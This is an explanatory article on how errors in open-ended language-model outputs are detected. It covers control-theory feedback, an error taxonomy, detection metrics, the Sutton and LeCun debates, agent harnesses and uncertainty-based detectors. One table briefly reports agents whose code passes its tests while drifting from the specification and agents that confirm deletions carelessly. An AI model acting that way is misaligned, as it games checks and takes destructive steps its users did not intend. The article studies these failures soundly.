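# Detecting Errors in Open-Ended AI Outputs Where No Physical Feedback Exists

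## Feedback loops, error signals and open-ended text

Error detection for open-ended AI outputs means finding what is wrong with a text, plan or analysis that an AI system has produced, when no instrument measures the result and no answer key defines a right answer. These systems are mostly large language models, which have learned from very large collections of text to continue a piece of writing. People now use them for legal memos, medical advice, research reports and much else. A model can produce a wrong paragraph as fluently as a right one, and unless somebody checks it, the error carries over into whatever the reader does next.

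Control engineering has dealt with a simpler kind of error for much longer, and its vocabulary is useful here. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) dates the general theory to 1948, when Norbert Wiener identified feedback as the mechanism by which systems regulate themselves. Feedback is information about an action's result that returns to the system and can change its next action. A system that acts with feedback is called closed-loop, and one that acts without it is called open-loop.

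### A heated room

Take a heater that should hold a room at 20 degrees. The wanted value, 20, is the reference, r. The room's actual temperature is y, and a thermometer, the sensor, measures it. A draught that takes away 5 degrees is a disturbance, d = −5. The controller is the device that chooses the heater's setting, u. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a setting of u bring an undisturbed room to exactly u degrees, so that

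y = u + d

In an open loop, the controller sets u = r = 20 and does not change it. The room settles at 15 and stays cold because u does not depend on y.

To close the loop, the controller has to use the thermometer. The difference r − y is the error signal, and the controller adds a multiple of it to the setting. The multiplier K is the gain:

u = r + K(r − y)

Putting this into the first equation gives y = r + K(r − y) + d. Collecting the terms in y gives (1 + K)y = (1 + K)r + d, and therefore

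y = r + d/(1 + K)

With K = 9 the draught's effect shrinks to a tenth. The room settles at 19.5 degrees, with the heater at 24.5.

Boyd's *Feedback control systems*, a lecture for engineering students at Stanford, makes the same division using a heated plate that should reach 150°F. In one case, the designer assumes that the plate warms by 1 degree per watt, but it actually warms by 0.9. The plate ends up 8 degrees too cold in open loop, where there is no feedback, but only about 1 degree off with feedback at a gain of 10. The controller responds only to the gap between the target and measured temperatures, so it needs no information about what the designer got wrong. Engineers value feedback so highly because it can correct faults that nobody foresaw.

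Half a degree of error remains in the room because the controller supplies extra heat only while there is an error to multiply. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the companion site to a control textbook, explains that a controller can remove this remaining error by also adding up the error over time, which engineers call integral action.

The feedback loop works because it has a measurable reference, a sensor independent of the controller, an error signal with a size and a direction, and little delay.

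A thermostat's reference, such as a dial setting of 20 degrees, is so simple that it is easy to overlook. The setting and the thermometer reading are on the same scale, so subtracting one from the other gives the error. "A good legal memo" is not a point on a scale like this, so the error in a draft can't be calculated by subtraction.

A feedback loop needs a measurement that is independent of the controller's assumptions. Suppose the thermometer breaks and the designer replaces it with a calculation: a heater set to u ought to produce u degrees, so the controller takes u as its reading. The error signal becomes r − u. The controller settles at u = r, where the error signal is exactly zero, but the room is at 15 degrees, whatever the gain. (A real thermometer must also be accurate. With K = 9, nine-tenths of any error in the reading ends up in the room.) A check on a text can fail in the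 same way if it draws on the assumptions that produced the text. A small experiment in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) offers tentative evidence of this. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, had to rank the earlier steps in its own failed conversations that most needed repair. Recovery cost averaged 21.2 with the model's ranking and 12.5 with the paper's proposed method. The paper suggests that the model may share some of the errors that caused the failure, but this is a guess, and a model of this size may simply be bad at the task.

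The sign of r − y determines whether to heat more or less, and its size determines by how much. A cheap thermostat can work with the sign alone, switching the heater on and off, but no thermostat could work with the size alone. A grade of 6 out of 10 for an essay is an error signal with only a size, because it gives the distance from the ideal without indicating what to change. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, raise this problem about training models to write web applications, where one overall reward does not show which parts of the program caused a failure. Comments in words carry more information than a number but are harder to use. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, note that AI agents, which are language models that call tools and act on the results, receive their feedback as text, such as compiler errors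 and search results, and that models tend to repeat their earlier plan without taking the feedback into account.

Delay limits what a feedback loop can correct. Lancaster University's *Closed-loop and open-loop control* gives the example of a quick hand movement towards a target. A simple visual reaction takes about 230 milliseconds, so the movement ends before feedback could steer it, and the nervous system has to plan the whole path in advance.

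Researchers disagree about how far language models lack feedback loops and error signals. Nosrati and colleagues, for example, describe training on human ratings as a control loop in its own right.

### Open-ended outputs and five kinds of error

An output is open-ended when many answers would be acceptable and no complete answer key exists. Advice, explanations, stories and research reports are open-ended, while answers to sums and multiple-choice questions are not. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that open-ended generation makes up 56.4% of real-world language model use.

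The word "complete" matters in that definition because partial keys are common. DeepResearch Bench II, a test for AI-written research reports, turns facts and inferences from expert-written survey articles into detailed criteria. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) describes this as provisionally converting openness into a set of checkable conditions. A report that meets all the criteria may still be wrong on points they don't cover.

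An error is an output, or part of one, that is false, unsupported, invalid in its reasoning, or unfit for what was asked, including by omission. One short text can contain every kind. Suppose a council officer gives a model an inspector's record of a footbridge. The bridge opened in 1974. Last month it passed a load test with ten people on it, and until workers replace a worn bearing, no more than ten may cross at a time. The officer asks for a three-sentence notice that tells walkers whether and how they may cross. The model produces this:

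> The footbridge opened in 1947 and is popular with school groups. It has stood for more than fifty years, so walkers can safely cross it today. Its remaining strength is enough to carry the weight of pedestrians, treated as a near-static load.

The date is a false claim. The bridge's popularity with school groups is an unsupported claim, which may well be true but has no evidence for or against it in the record. The second sentence contains invalid reasoning. Walkers can cross safely, but the evidence for this is the load test, not the bridge's age, since old bridges also fail. Leaving out the limit of ten people is an omission. The last sentence is unfit for its purpose because walkers can't use it, even though an engineer could accept it.

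These errors call for different checks. Anyone with the record can quickly correct the date. To find the unsupported claim, a checker has to search the whole record and find no support for it. A checker who looks only at conclusions will pass the bad argument, because its conclusion is true. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of tests that grade only an agent's final answer. Unfitness depends on who will read the text and what the officer asked for. The omission is the hardest to see, because a checker who goes through the notice sentence by sentence will find no words that reveal it. Here it is also the most dangerous of the five, because a school party of thirty would read the notice and keep walking.

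Real systems make the same kinds of mistake. Yu and colleagues studied agents that search the web and write long reports, and sorted the failures in the writing into three types. The agents filled gaps in the evidence with unsupported material, passed over contradictions between sources, and drifted from the task. The researchers say a good report must be grounded in its sources, consistent across them and complete.

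Omissions can far outnumber false statements. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared two Google models' long answers about cancer-research papers with experts' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out 68 pieces of information that the experts had included, and made no statements that counted as hallucinations or distortions. Gemini 2.5 Flash left out 64 and made 2 such statements. Most of the omissions were minor, except on questions of method. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers also contained 51 points, all supported by the papers, that the experts had left out, so the reliability of an omission count depends on the quality of the reference answer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) instead counts a missing fact when a competent expert would consider it necessary for the task, which is a better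 standard but requires an expert.

The popular word for an AI error, "hallucination", covers only some errors, and writers disagree about which ones. Liu, Gangal and colleagues trace the word's history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025). Machine translation researchers used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. In summarization research, it came to mean anything the source did not support, even if true. Later it also came to cover fluent but factually wrong text. *HAD* (2025) combines the two later senses, applying the word to output that appears credible but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context provided.

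Liu and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a text contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a stated reference, such as a document, a database or the state of a web page. If the reference doesn't settle whether a claim is true, they class the claim as "unknown" rather than as a hallucination. They treat bad plans and ignored instructions as other kinds of error. The wrong date is therefore a hallucination under their definition but the remark about school groups is not, whereas the definition in *HAD* includes both. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) goes further and allows that a hallucination may not be an error at all if no source can support or contradict it. Liu and colleagues' definition applies only to claims that a text makes, so it doesn't cover the missing limit of ten people. A product that halves "hallucinations" in this sense may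 not reduce omissions at all.

### Detecting, locating and correcting

In the heated room, a nonzero r − y shows that something is wrong, and its value determines what the heater should do about it. With text, detecting, locating and correcting an error are separate tasks. Detecting an error means judging that an output is wrong somewhere. Locating it means finding the passage or step at fault. Correcting it means replacing the faulty part with something right without spoiling the rest.

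*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) was an early study to measure the difference between finding errors and correcting them. The researchers collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. Human annotators with no special expertise marked four of the five types of puzzle and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, 52.87% of the time. When the researchers supplied the location of the first mistake, performance rose on all five types of puzzle.

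This weakness persisted for a time in models newer than GPT-4. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports it in models that solve mathematical problems well, even when they are given the correct solution. The layout of the text also makes a difference. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models reason in separate, labelled steps, and sent back only the solutions that an outside check had found wrong. The models then located faulty steps well enough to gain 20–40% from correction, but they did not have to detect which solutions were wrong.

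The opposite failure also occurs. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 language models on pairs of clinical notes that differed in one sentence, correct in one note and medically wrong in the other. The models judged each note separately and had to cite their evidence. They often flagged both notes as erroneous. On the largest of the four test sets, in an average of 70% of these failed pairs, the model had cited the right sentence in the erroneous note, so it had found the place but could not tell the wrong version from the right one.

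### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A detector can fail in two ways. A miss is an error that it lets through, and a false alarm is a flag on an output that is fine. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that a detector catches 80% of the wrong ones and flags 10% of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good | 95 | 855 | 950 |
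| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

If a detector flags four-fifths of wrong outputs and a tenth of good ones, and 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, it will raise 135 flags, of which 40 are correct. Most of the flags are false because the base rate, the share of outputs that are wrong, is low, and good outputs far outnumber bad ones. If 500 of the outputs were wrong, the same detector would raise 450 flags, and 400 would be correct. If only 10 were wrong, it would raise 107 flags, and 8 would be correct. So as a model improves and its errors become rarer, each flag is less likely to be correct, even though the detector is no worse.

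Whether the detector is worth using depends on how much harm missed errors and false alarms cause. A reviewer who reads only the 135 flagged outputs reads less than a seventh of the material and finds four-fifths of the errors. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a newsletter, but the 10 missed errors may make the detector unsuitable for prescriptions.

Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses the threshold above which an output is flagged. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong output as more suspect than a random correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two wrong outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct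 ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong output scores higher in five of the six possible wrong-correct pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

If the detector in the table gives only a flag or no flag, its AUROC is 0.85. Across pairs of one wrong and one correct output, it flags only the wrong one in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs and treats the two alike in another 26%, which count half. AUROC stays at 0.85 whether 10, 50 or 500 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, but the share of flagged outputs that are actually wrong rises from 7% to 89%. AUROC measures how well a detector separates wrong outputs from correct ones, so a user also needs the base rate to know whether the flags are worth reading.

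Other summary figures can be high even when a detector barely separates wrong outputs from correct ones. F1, a common one, combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are real. If half of all notes contain an error, a detector that flags every note gets an F1 of 0.67. On the largest test set of Zhang and Beheshti, the three models with the highest F1 were the three worst at judging both notes of a pair correctly. One of them, Gemma 3-4B, caught 94.2% of the errors across all the tests but also flagged 92.8% of the correct notes. At those rates, it would raise about 929 flags on the 1,000 outputs above, of which 47, or 5%, would be real, no better than picking outputs at random. Thirteen of the 15 models judged both notes correctly in fewer than 25% of pairs, the rate expected from coin tosses. These were open models small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines.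 Stronger models do better. On the largest test set, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judged both notes correctly in 42.3% of pairs, compared with 24.3% for the best of the 15.

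## The argument that a language model has no error signal

Some researchers conclude from comparisons like the one with a thermostat that language models cannot be trusted with open-ended work. Their argument has three steps:

1. An agent acts reliably only if the results of its actions correct it.
2. A language model that writes a text does not observe what the text brings about.
3. Its errors therefore persist or build up.

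Reliable action does not always need correction. In an undisturbed room, a heater set to 20 degrees can produce exactly that temperature without a thermometer, and a pocket calculator works reliably without feedback. An agent needs feedback when something can go wrong that neither it nor its designer foresaw. This happens often in open-ended writing. For example, a statute may have changed last month, or a patient's record may omit an allergy.

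An error can persist without growing. The draughty room stays 5 degrees too cold all day but gets no colder. A ship that steers one degree off course, however, is 1.7 km from its intended track after 100 km and 17 km after 1,000 km, because each hour's drift adds to the drift before it. Wang and colleagues note that disturbances accumulate without limit in an open-loop system unless the system is naturally stable.

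### Sutton's argument and Patel's replies

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that language models have no ground truth. A model that answers a user gets no feedback about the right thing to say, because nothing in its set-up defines it. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. A program that models the world can check its predictions against events. Sutton argued that a language model can predict what a person would say but makes no prediction that events could contradict. If the user responds unexpectedly, he said, the model makes no adjustment.

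Patel replied that a model will predict the user's response if someone asks it to. Sutton answered that a prediction counts only if the predictor changes when the prediction is wrong. Patel then pointed to models that give up on one approach to a maths problem and try another, and to training itself, in which a model guesses the next token (a word or part of a word) and learns from the mismatch. Sutton regards the next token as an action, what the model should say, rather than the world's response to that action.

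Sutton conceded more about mathematics. Patel observed that models trained to solve hard problems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they seemed to have the goal of getting the mathematics right. Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that the empirical world is different because an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions there. This shifts the dispute from language models in general to the fields in which something can check the answer.

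Patel's example of a model that restarts a problem is weaker than it looks because the model is reacting to its own text, much like the heater that uses its own setting as a temperature reading. A better counterexample is a user who writes back that the footbridge opened in 1974, not 1947. The model's next answer will usually change, so the user's message is feedback. Sutton is right that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same, but the model's behaviour can still change.

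In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, a written reply from October 2025, Patel argued that imitation and learning from results work together. A model starting from nothing would almost never receive a reward, but one that has learned from human text gets some hard problems right, so training on results has correct answers to reward. He also granted that Sutton had identified real gaps, including models' inability to learn on the job.

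### Feedback in training and feedback in use

Sutton later put more weight on what happens after training. At MIT in May 2026, he said that an intelligent agent must be able to tell for itself that it is doing well, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). In June he argued that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Oak Lab, which he launched in July with his former student Khurram Javed, aims to build agents that learn while they run.

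In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast about the company, Sutton said that a language model's knowledge is correct because people made sure it was during the later stages of training, then froze it. This seems to concede that a model's answers can be right or wrong. The remaining objection is that correction stops once the model is in use.

A heater manufacturer can test a heater in many rooms and adjust the dial until "20" gives 20 degrees in a typical one. That feedback shapes the heater, but without a thermometer the heater can't respond to a draught in one customer's room. Training calibrates a model in a similar way, and it can involve a great deal of feedback. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from training on fixed datasets to training in environments, where a model runs code or opens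 a web page and receives an observation and a reward. This training feedback doesn't indicate whether a memo the model writes later cites a repealed law.

The reward also carries little information. Patel estimates that a model trained only on final outcomes learns on the order of one bit per attempt, even though an attempt may be tens of thousands of tokens long.

A correction can reach a model during use in two ways. Javed explained in the Sequoia Capital podcast that new text in the context window, which the model reads before it answers, changes the model's state and so its next prediction. The effect lasts as long as the text stays there. A company can also retrain the model on what its users did. Javed's example was Cursor, a code editor that updates its autocomplete model using batches of data from many users. He considers this inefficient for someone who wants to teach the model something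 specific to their own work.

Sutton wants a model's weights to change continually, although he told the MIT audience that reliable methods for this do not exist yet. Such methods would solve only part of the problem, because a model that updated its weights after every legal memo would still need somebody or something to establish which memos were wrong.

### Rewards grounded in experience

Sutton had already proposed a source for that information with David Silver, a former student known for the game-playing program AlphaZero. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an agent's answer before anyone has acted on it. An agent that learns from such ratings can't discover a strategy better than its raters realise. They write that without contact with reality, the agent becomes an "echo chamber of existing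 human knowledge".

Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which come from measuring the consequences of a system's actions. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials research system from the tensile strength of a sample. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Silver and Sutton count adaptation within the context window as learning, so their proposal doesn't require changing the model's weights.

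For the footbridge notice, a grounded signal might be a count of the people on the bridge. If groups of thirty keep crossing after the notice goes up, the notice has failed, however well it reads. The count would show that the limit of ten people is missing, but not that the date is wrong. It would also be available only after thirty people had stood on a bridge that should carry at most ten.

A grounded signal may not track the truth either. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes likes, sales and profit, and a false article can earn more likes than a true one. To address this, they propose a reward function that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal, with the user's satisfaction helping to correct the function. This is plausible for getting fit or learning Spanish, where the goal suggests a quantity to measure. It is harder for a memo that advises a client not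 to sue, because if the client follows the advice, no lawsuit will take place that could show whether the advice was good.

### LeCun's argument from compounding error

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a language model's errors build up as it writes. The model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. Let e be the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

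P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes this formula from LeCun's slides. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 200-step answer, about a paragraph of text, is correct with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens at this error rate, and about every 700 tokens at 0.1%.

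The algebra is correct, so any weakness must lie in the assumptions. Miranda identifies three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and nothing later repairs them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

The number of answers that contain an error depends heavily on whether token errors are independent. With 100 answers of 200 tokens each and 1% of all tokens wrong, there are 200 wrong tokens. If these errors are independent, about 13 answers contain none. If they come in runs of 20, there are only ten runs, so at least 90 answers contain no errors. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that errors do cluster, because after one consequential mistake the model continues in a way that agrees with it. More answers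 are then entirely right, but the wrong ones are fluent and consistent, which makes them harder to spot.

Arbuzov and colleagues also argue that most of the risk lies in a small set of key tokens, such as facts and logical connectives. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. Concentrating the same number of errors in fewer tokens does not make a fully correct answer more likely. A 200-token answer with a 1% error rate contains two errors on average. If both fall among 18 key tokens (9% of the answer), each key token has an 11% chance of being wrong, and the whole answer has a 12% chance of being correct, slightly less than if the risk were spread evenly. The argument therefore also needs the hypothesis that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If a 400-token answer still has only 18 key tokens, its chance of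 being correct stays at 12%, whereas LeCun's formula gives about 2%. The paper supports this hypothesis with results from other studies but has not fitted it to measured error rates.

Repair changes the result most. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, in which an answer that has gone wrong can recover. Let r be the chance of recovery at each step, and pₙ the chance of being on track after n steps. Then

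pₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)pₙ + r(1 − pₙ)

and over a long text pₙ settles at r/(r + e). With e at 1% and r at 10%, the answer is on track 91% of the time, whatever its length. With r at 1%, the figure is 50%. Only when r is zero does the equation reduce to LeCun's formula and fall towards nothing. A formal version of the argument in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) likewise assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

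In a maths problem, only the final answer counts, so an earlier mistake does no harm if the model corrects it by the end. In a memo, a false sentence on page two stays false even if the reasoning is sound again by page three, so someone has to go back and edit it.

Models in 2026 complete tasks too long for the pessimistic numbers to be right. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 77.0% of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Suppose that a run takes 20,000 tokens. At a 1% error rate without repair, the chance of success would be less than 1 in 10⁸⁷. To succeed 77% of the time, the model could make a fatal error only about once every 77,000 tokens. Either fatal errors are extremely rare or something repairs many of them, and the success rate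 alone can't show which. The Decoder reports that in a later debate LeCun accepted that token prediction works for language and directed his criticism at its use for video and the physical world.

### The harness as the controller

Zhang and colleagues assign the job of detecting errors to the harness, the software that runs a model's tools and returns the results to it. They describe the model as open-loop and the harness as the controller that closes the loop. The model's only input is the context that the harness assembles. It keeps no memory between steps beyond what the harness puts back, and it can correct itself only through feedback that the harness supplies. When a coding agent proposes an edit, for example, the harness applies it, runs the tests and adds any failures to the context for the model's next edit.

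The choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with the Claude Code harness. The six leading models differed by only 4.9 points when all used the standard harness. These figures do not isolate the effect of feedback, since harnesses also differ in their tools and how they present the task.

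The model still has to use what the harness returns. Models often repeat a failed plan, so Wang and colleagues recommend that after a failed test the harness reject any edit that lacks a written diagnosis. They also assign the roles differently, treating the model as the regulator and the tool results as its feedback signal. On either account, the results return to the model by a path outside it.

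A harness can give a model feedback on some errors but not others. Zhang and colleagues call a run stable if its expected distance from the goal never grows, and they assume that each task comes with a suitable measure of distance. The number of failing tests might serve for code, but nobody has such a measure for a legal memo. They also define control lag as the number of steps between detecting an anomaly and getting a correction to the model. Their examples of anomalies are a tool failure, a malformed output and an empty result. A notice that gives 1947 instead of 1974 involves none of these, so a harness could have no control lag and still publish the wrong date.

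### Code, computer use and research

How much a harness can return depends on the work. Wang and colleagues rank three domains by the quality of their feedback, from best to worst:

| Domain | What comes back | When | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Pass or fail on each test | Immediately | The program passes its tests while drifting from the original specification |
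| Computer use | Screenshots, command output and exit codes | Immediately | The agent confirms a deletion as readily as it clicks "Next" |
| Automated research | Evidence for or against a hypothesis | Late and sparsely | The agent keeps collecting papers without revising its hypotheses |

The ranking is a reasoned judgement, not a measurement. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent with sparser feedback should act more cautiously. Much open-ended writing belongs near the bottom of the table. A research agent can run an experiment, but the real test of a legal memo may be a court ruling that comes years later or never.

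A single research report may contain a sum that a program can recompute, a quotation that anyone can compare with its source, a forecast that will take two years to test and a recommendation that nobody will ever test. Ranking each claim by how easily it can be checked is therefore more useful than ranking the report as a whole.

### Where the comparison with machines breaks

Unlike a thermostat's error signal, a verdict of "wrong" on a memo doesn't show which way to correct it. Like any yes-or-no answer, the verdict carries at most one bit of information. Finding one bad sentence among 64 takes six such answers, even if each question halves the number of candidates, and the answers don't supply the correct wording.

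Raising the gain has no counterpart for a language model either. A higher K makes the heater respond more strongly to the same half-degree of error, but telling a model more forcefully that its memo is wrong gives it no more information for correcting the memo. A controller can also approach its target in small steps, because a slightly higher setting makes the room slightly warmer. Text lacks this smoothness, since adding the word "not" can reverse a memo's advice.

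The comparison can also overstate how well machines with sensors detect errors. A lane-keeping system measures a car's distance from the centre of its lane and steers to bring that distance to zero. It can hold the lane perfectly while the car heads to the wrong town, because nobody gave it a destination to compare with the car's position. A coding agent is in the same situation when its program passes every test but does something the customer didn't want.

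A machine therefore has an error signal only for the quantities somebody chose to measure, and a system that writes text can also have one for the quantities somebody chooses to measure in its output.

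## Uncertainty as a sign of error

Anyone can measure a model's uncertainty from its output, without a reference document, an expert or a second model. This could help detect errors if the model is less certain of its wrong answers than of its right ones. However, the measurement depends on the same model that may have made the error, so it may be unreliable too.

### Signals from the answering model

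A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, so an answer can be scored by the probabilities of its tokens. Multiplying these probabilities gives longer answers lower scores. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens scores 0.59 and one of 20 tokens scores 0.12. Many researchers therefore use an average, such as perplexity, which is 1.11 for both answers. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, point out that these scores need no extra computation by the model, which has already produced the probabilities, but that many commercial interfaces do not supply them. Token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts. For example, "It opened in 1974" and "It dates from 1974" split the probability between them even though they give the same date.

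A user can also ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model, but the stated confidence is itself generated text and may correlate only weakly with accuracy.

A fact is also suspect if it changes when a model is asked the same question again. Models pick tokens partly at random, so their answers can vary. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, samples several answers to a question and flags the sentences on which they disagree. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the intuition behind it, which is that answers based on knowledge are more consistent than answers that are not.

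Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to each token). The method requires answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. It also requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models do not have.

### Semantic entropy

Differently worded answers can mean the same thing, so counting distinct wordings overstates the disagreement between them. Semantic entropy, the subject of a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues, counts meanings instead. The procedure has three steps:

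1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A smaller language model usually makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers spread across them.

If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose that somebody asks a model ten times when the footbridge opened, without giving it the inspector's record. Seven answers say 1947, two say 1974 and one says 1957. Then

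H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Entropy is measured in nats here because the formula uses natural logarithms. For ten answers, it ranges from 0, when all give the same year, to ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, when each gives a different year.

If seven answers had been 1974, the correct year, and two had been 1947, the entropy would still be 0.80. The score is a sign that the model has trouble with the question, but it doesn't show which answer to keep. A more serious problem is that ten answers of 1947 would score 0, the same as ten answers of 1974. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* therefore describes semantic entropy as a detector for a subset of hallucinations.

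### What later tests found

Early papers tested these detectors on different models and datasets, which made their figures hard to compare. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on the same answers from four open models, across 17 datasets. Here are some of their AUROCs for two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B:

| Signal | Questions, Llama | Questions, Qwen | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Qwen |
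|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| A probe (SAPLMA) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The probe does best in every column, though it had the advantage of training on marked answers from each dataset. On Llama's calls to software tools it reached 0.93. Perplexity, which takes almost no extra computation, matches or beats SelfCheckGPT on questions. Every method does worse on summaries, the more open-ended of the two tasks, and semantic entropy is barely better than guessing there. The models are small, and the detectors that compare answers had only five samples each, so the methods could probably do better than these figures.

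Semantic entropy still detects errors poorly with a stronger model, however. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on seven datasets with ten or more answers per question. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the newest of their four models, the standard version of semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62. A score built from token probabilities did better, at 0.56 to 0.81. For GPT-5.4, that score amounted to how much the model's average token probability varied between answers, so answers that agreed in meaning still carried some information about error. No method was best on every dataset, and on each one the difference between the best method and at least one other was within the statistical uncertainty.

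Some older AUROCs are also less reliable than they look. Computing an AUROC requires knowing which answers were wrong, and many researchers have judged this automatically by measuring word overlap with a reference answer. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found that some common overlap measures tend to mark long answers wrong. Sequence probability also gives long answers a bad score, so the two tend to agree on long answers even when those answers are correct. Under such measures, an answer's token count was competitive with other methods as an error detector. It ranked last when the answers were marked by a language model, whose marking matched human judgement much better.

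Probes have a similar problem when related questions appear in both training and test data. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested a probe on questions about scientists. Its AUROC was about 0.63 when the test scientists were absent from the training data and 0.81 when a random split allowed the same scientists to appear in both sets. The probe had presumably learned, in part, about particular scientists.

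### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply sounds certain, but semantic entropy would flag the question because the answers disagree. The paper offers an explanation of why a model can sound certain when it is uncertain.

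During pretraining, a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. Its probabilities can also be used to classify plausible statements as valid or invalid. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate. The bound has two correction terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated.

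A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. A calibrated model can still be unable to pick out its own errors. For example, a model that answers 70% of questions correctly and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, and they reprint a result in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

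Birthdays show how the bound works. They follow no pattern, so a model cannot tell whether a birthday it has never seen is correct. The share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much remains unseen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if its training text contained no errors.

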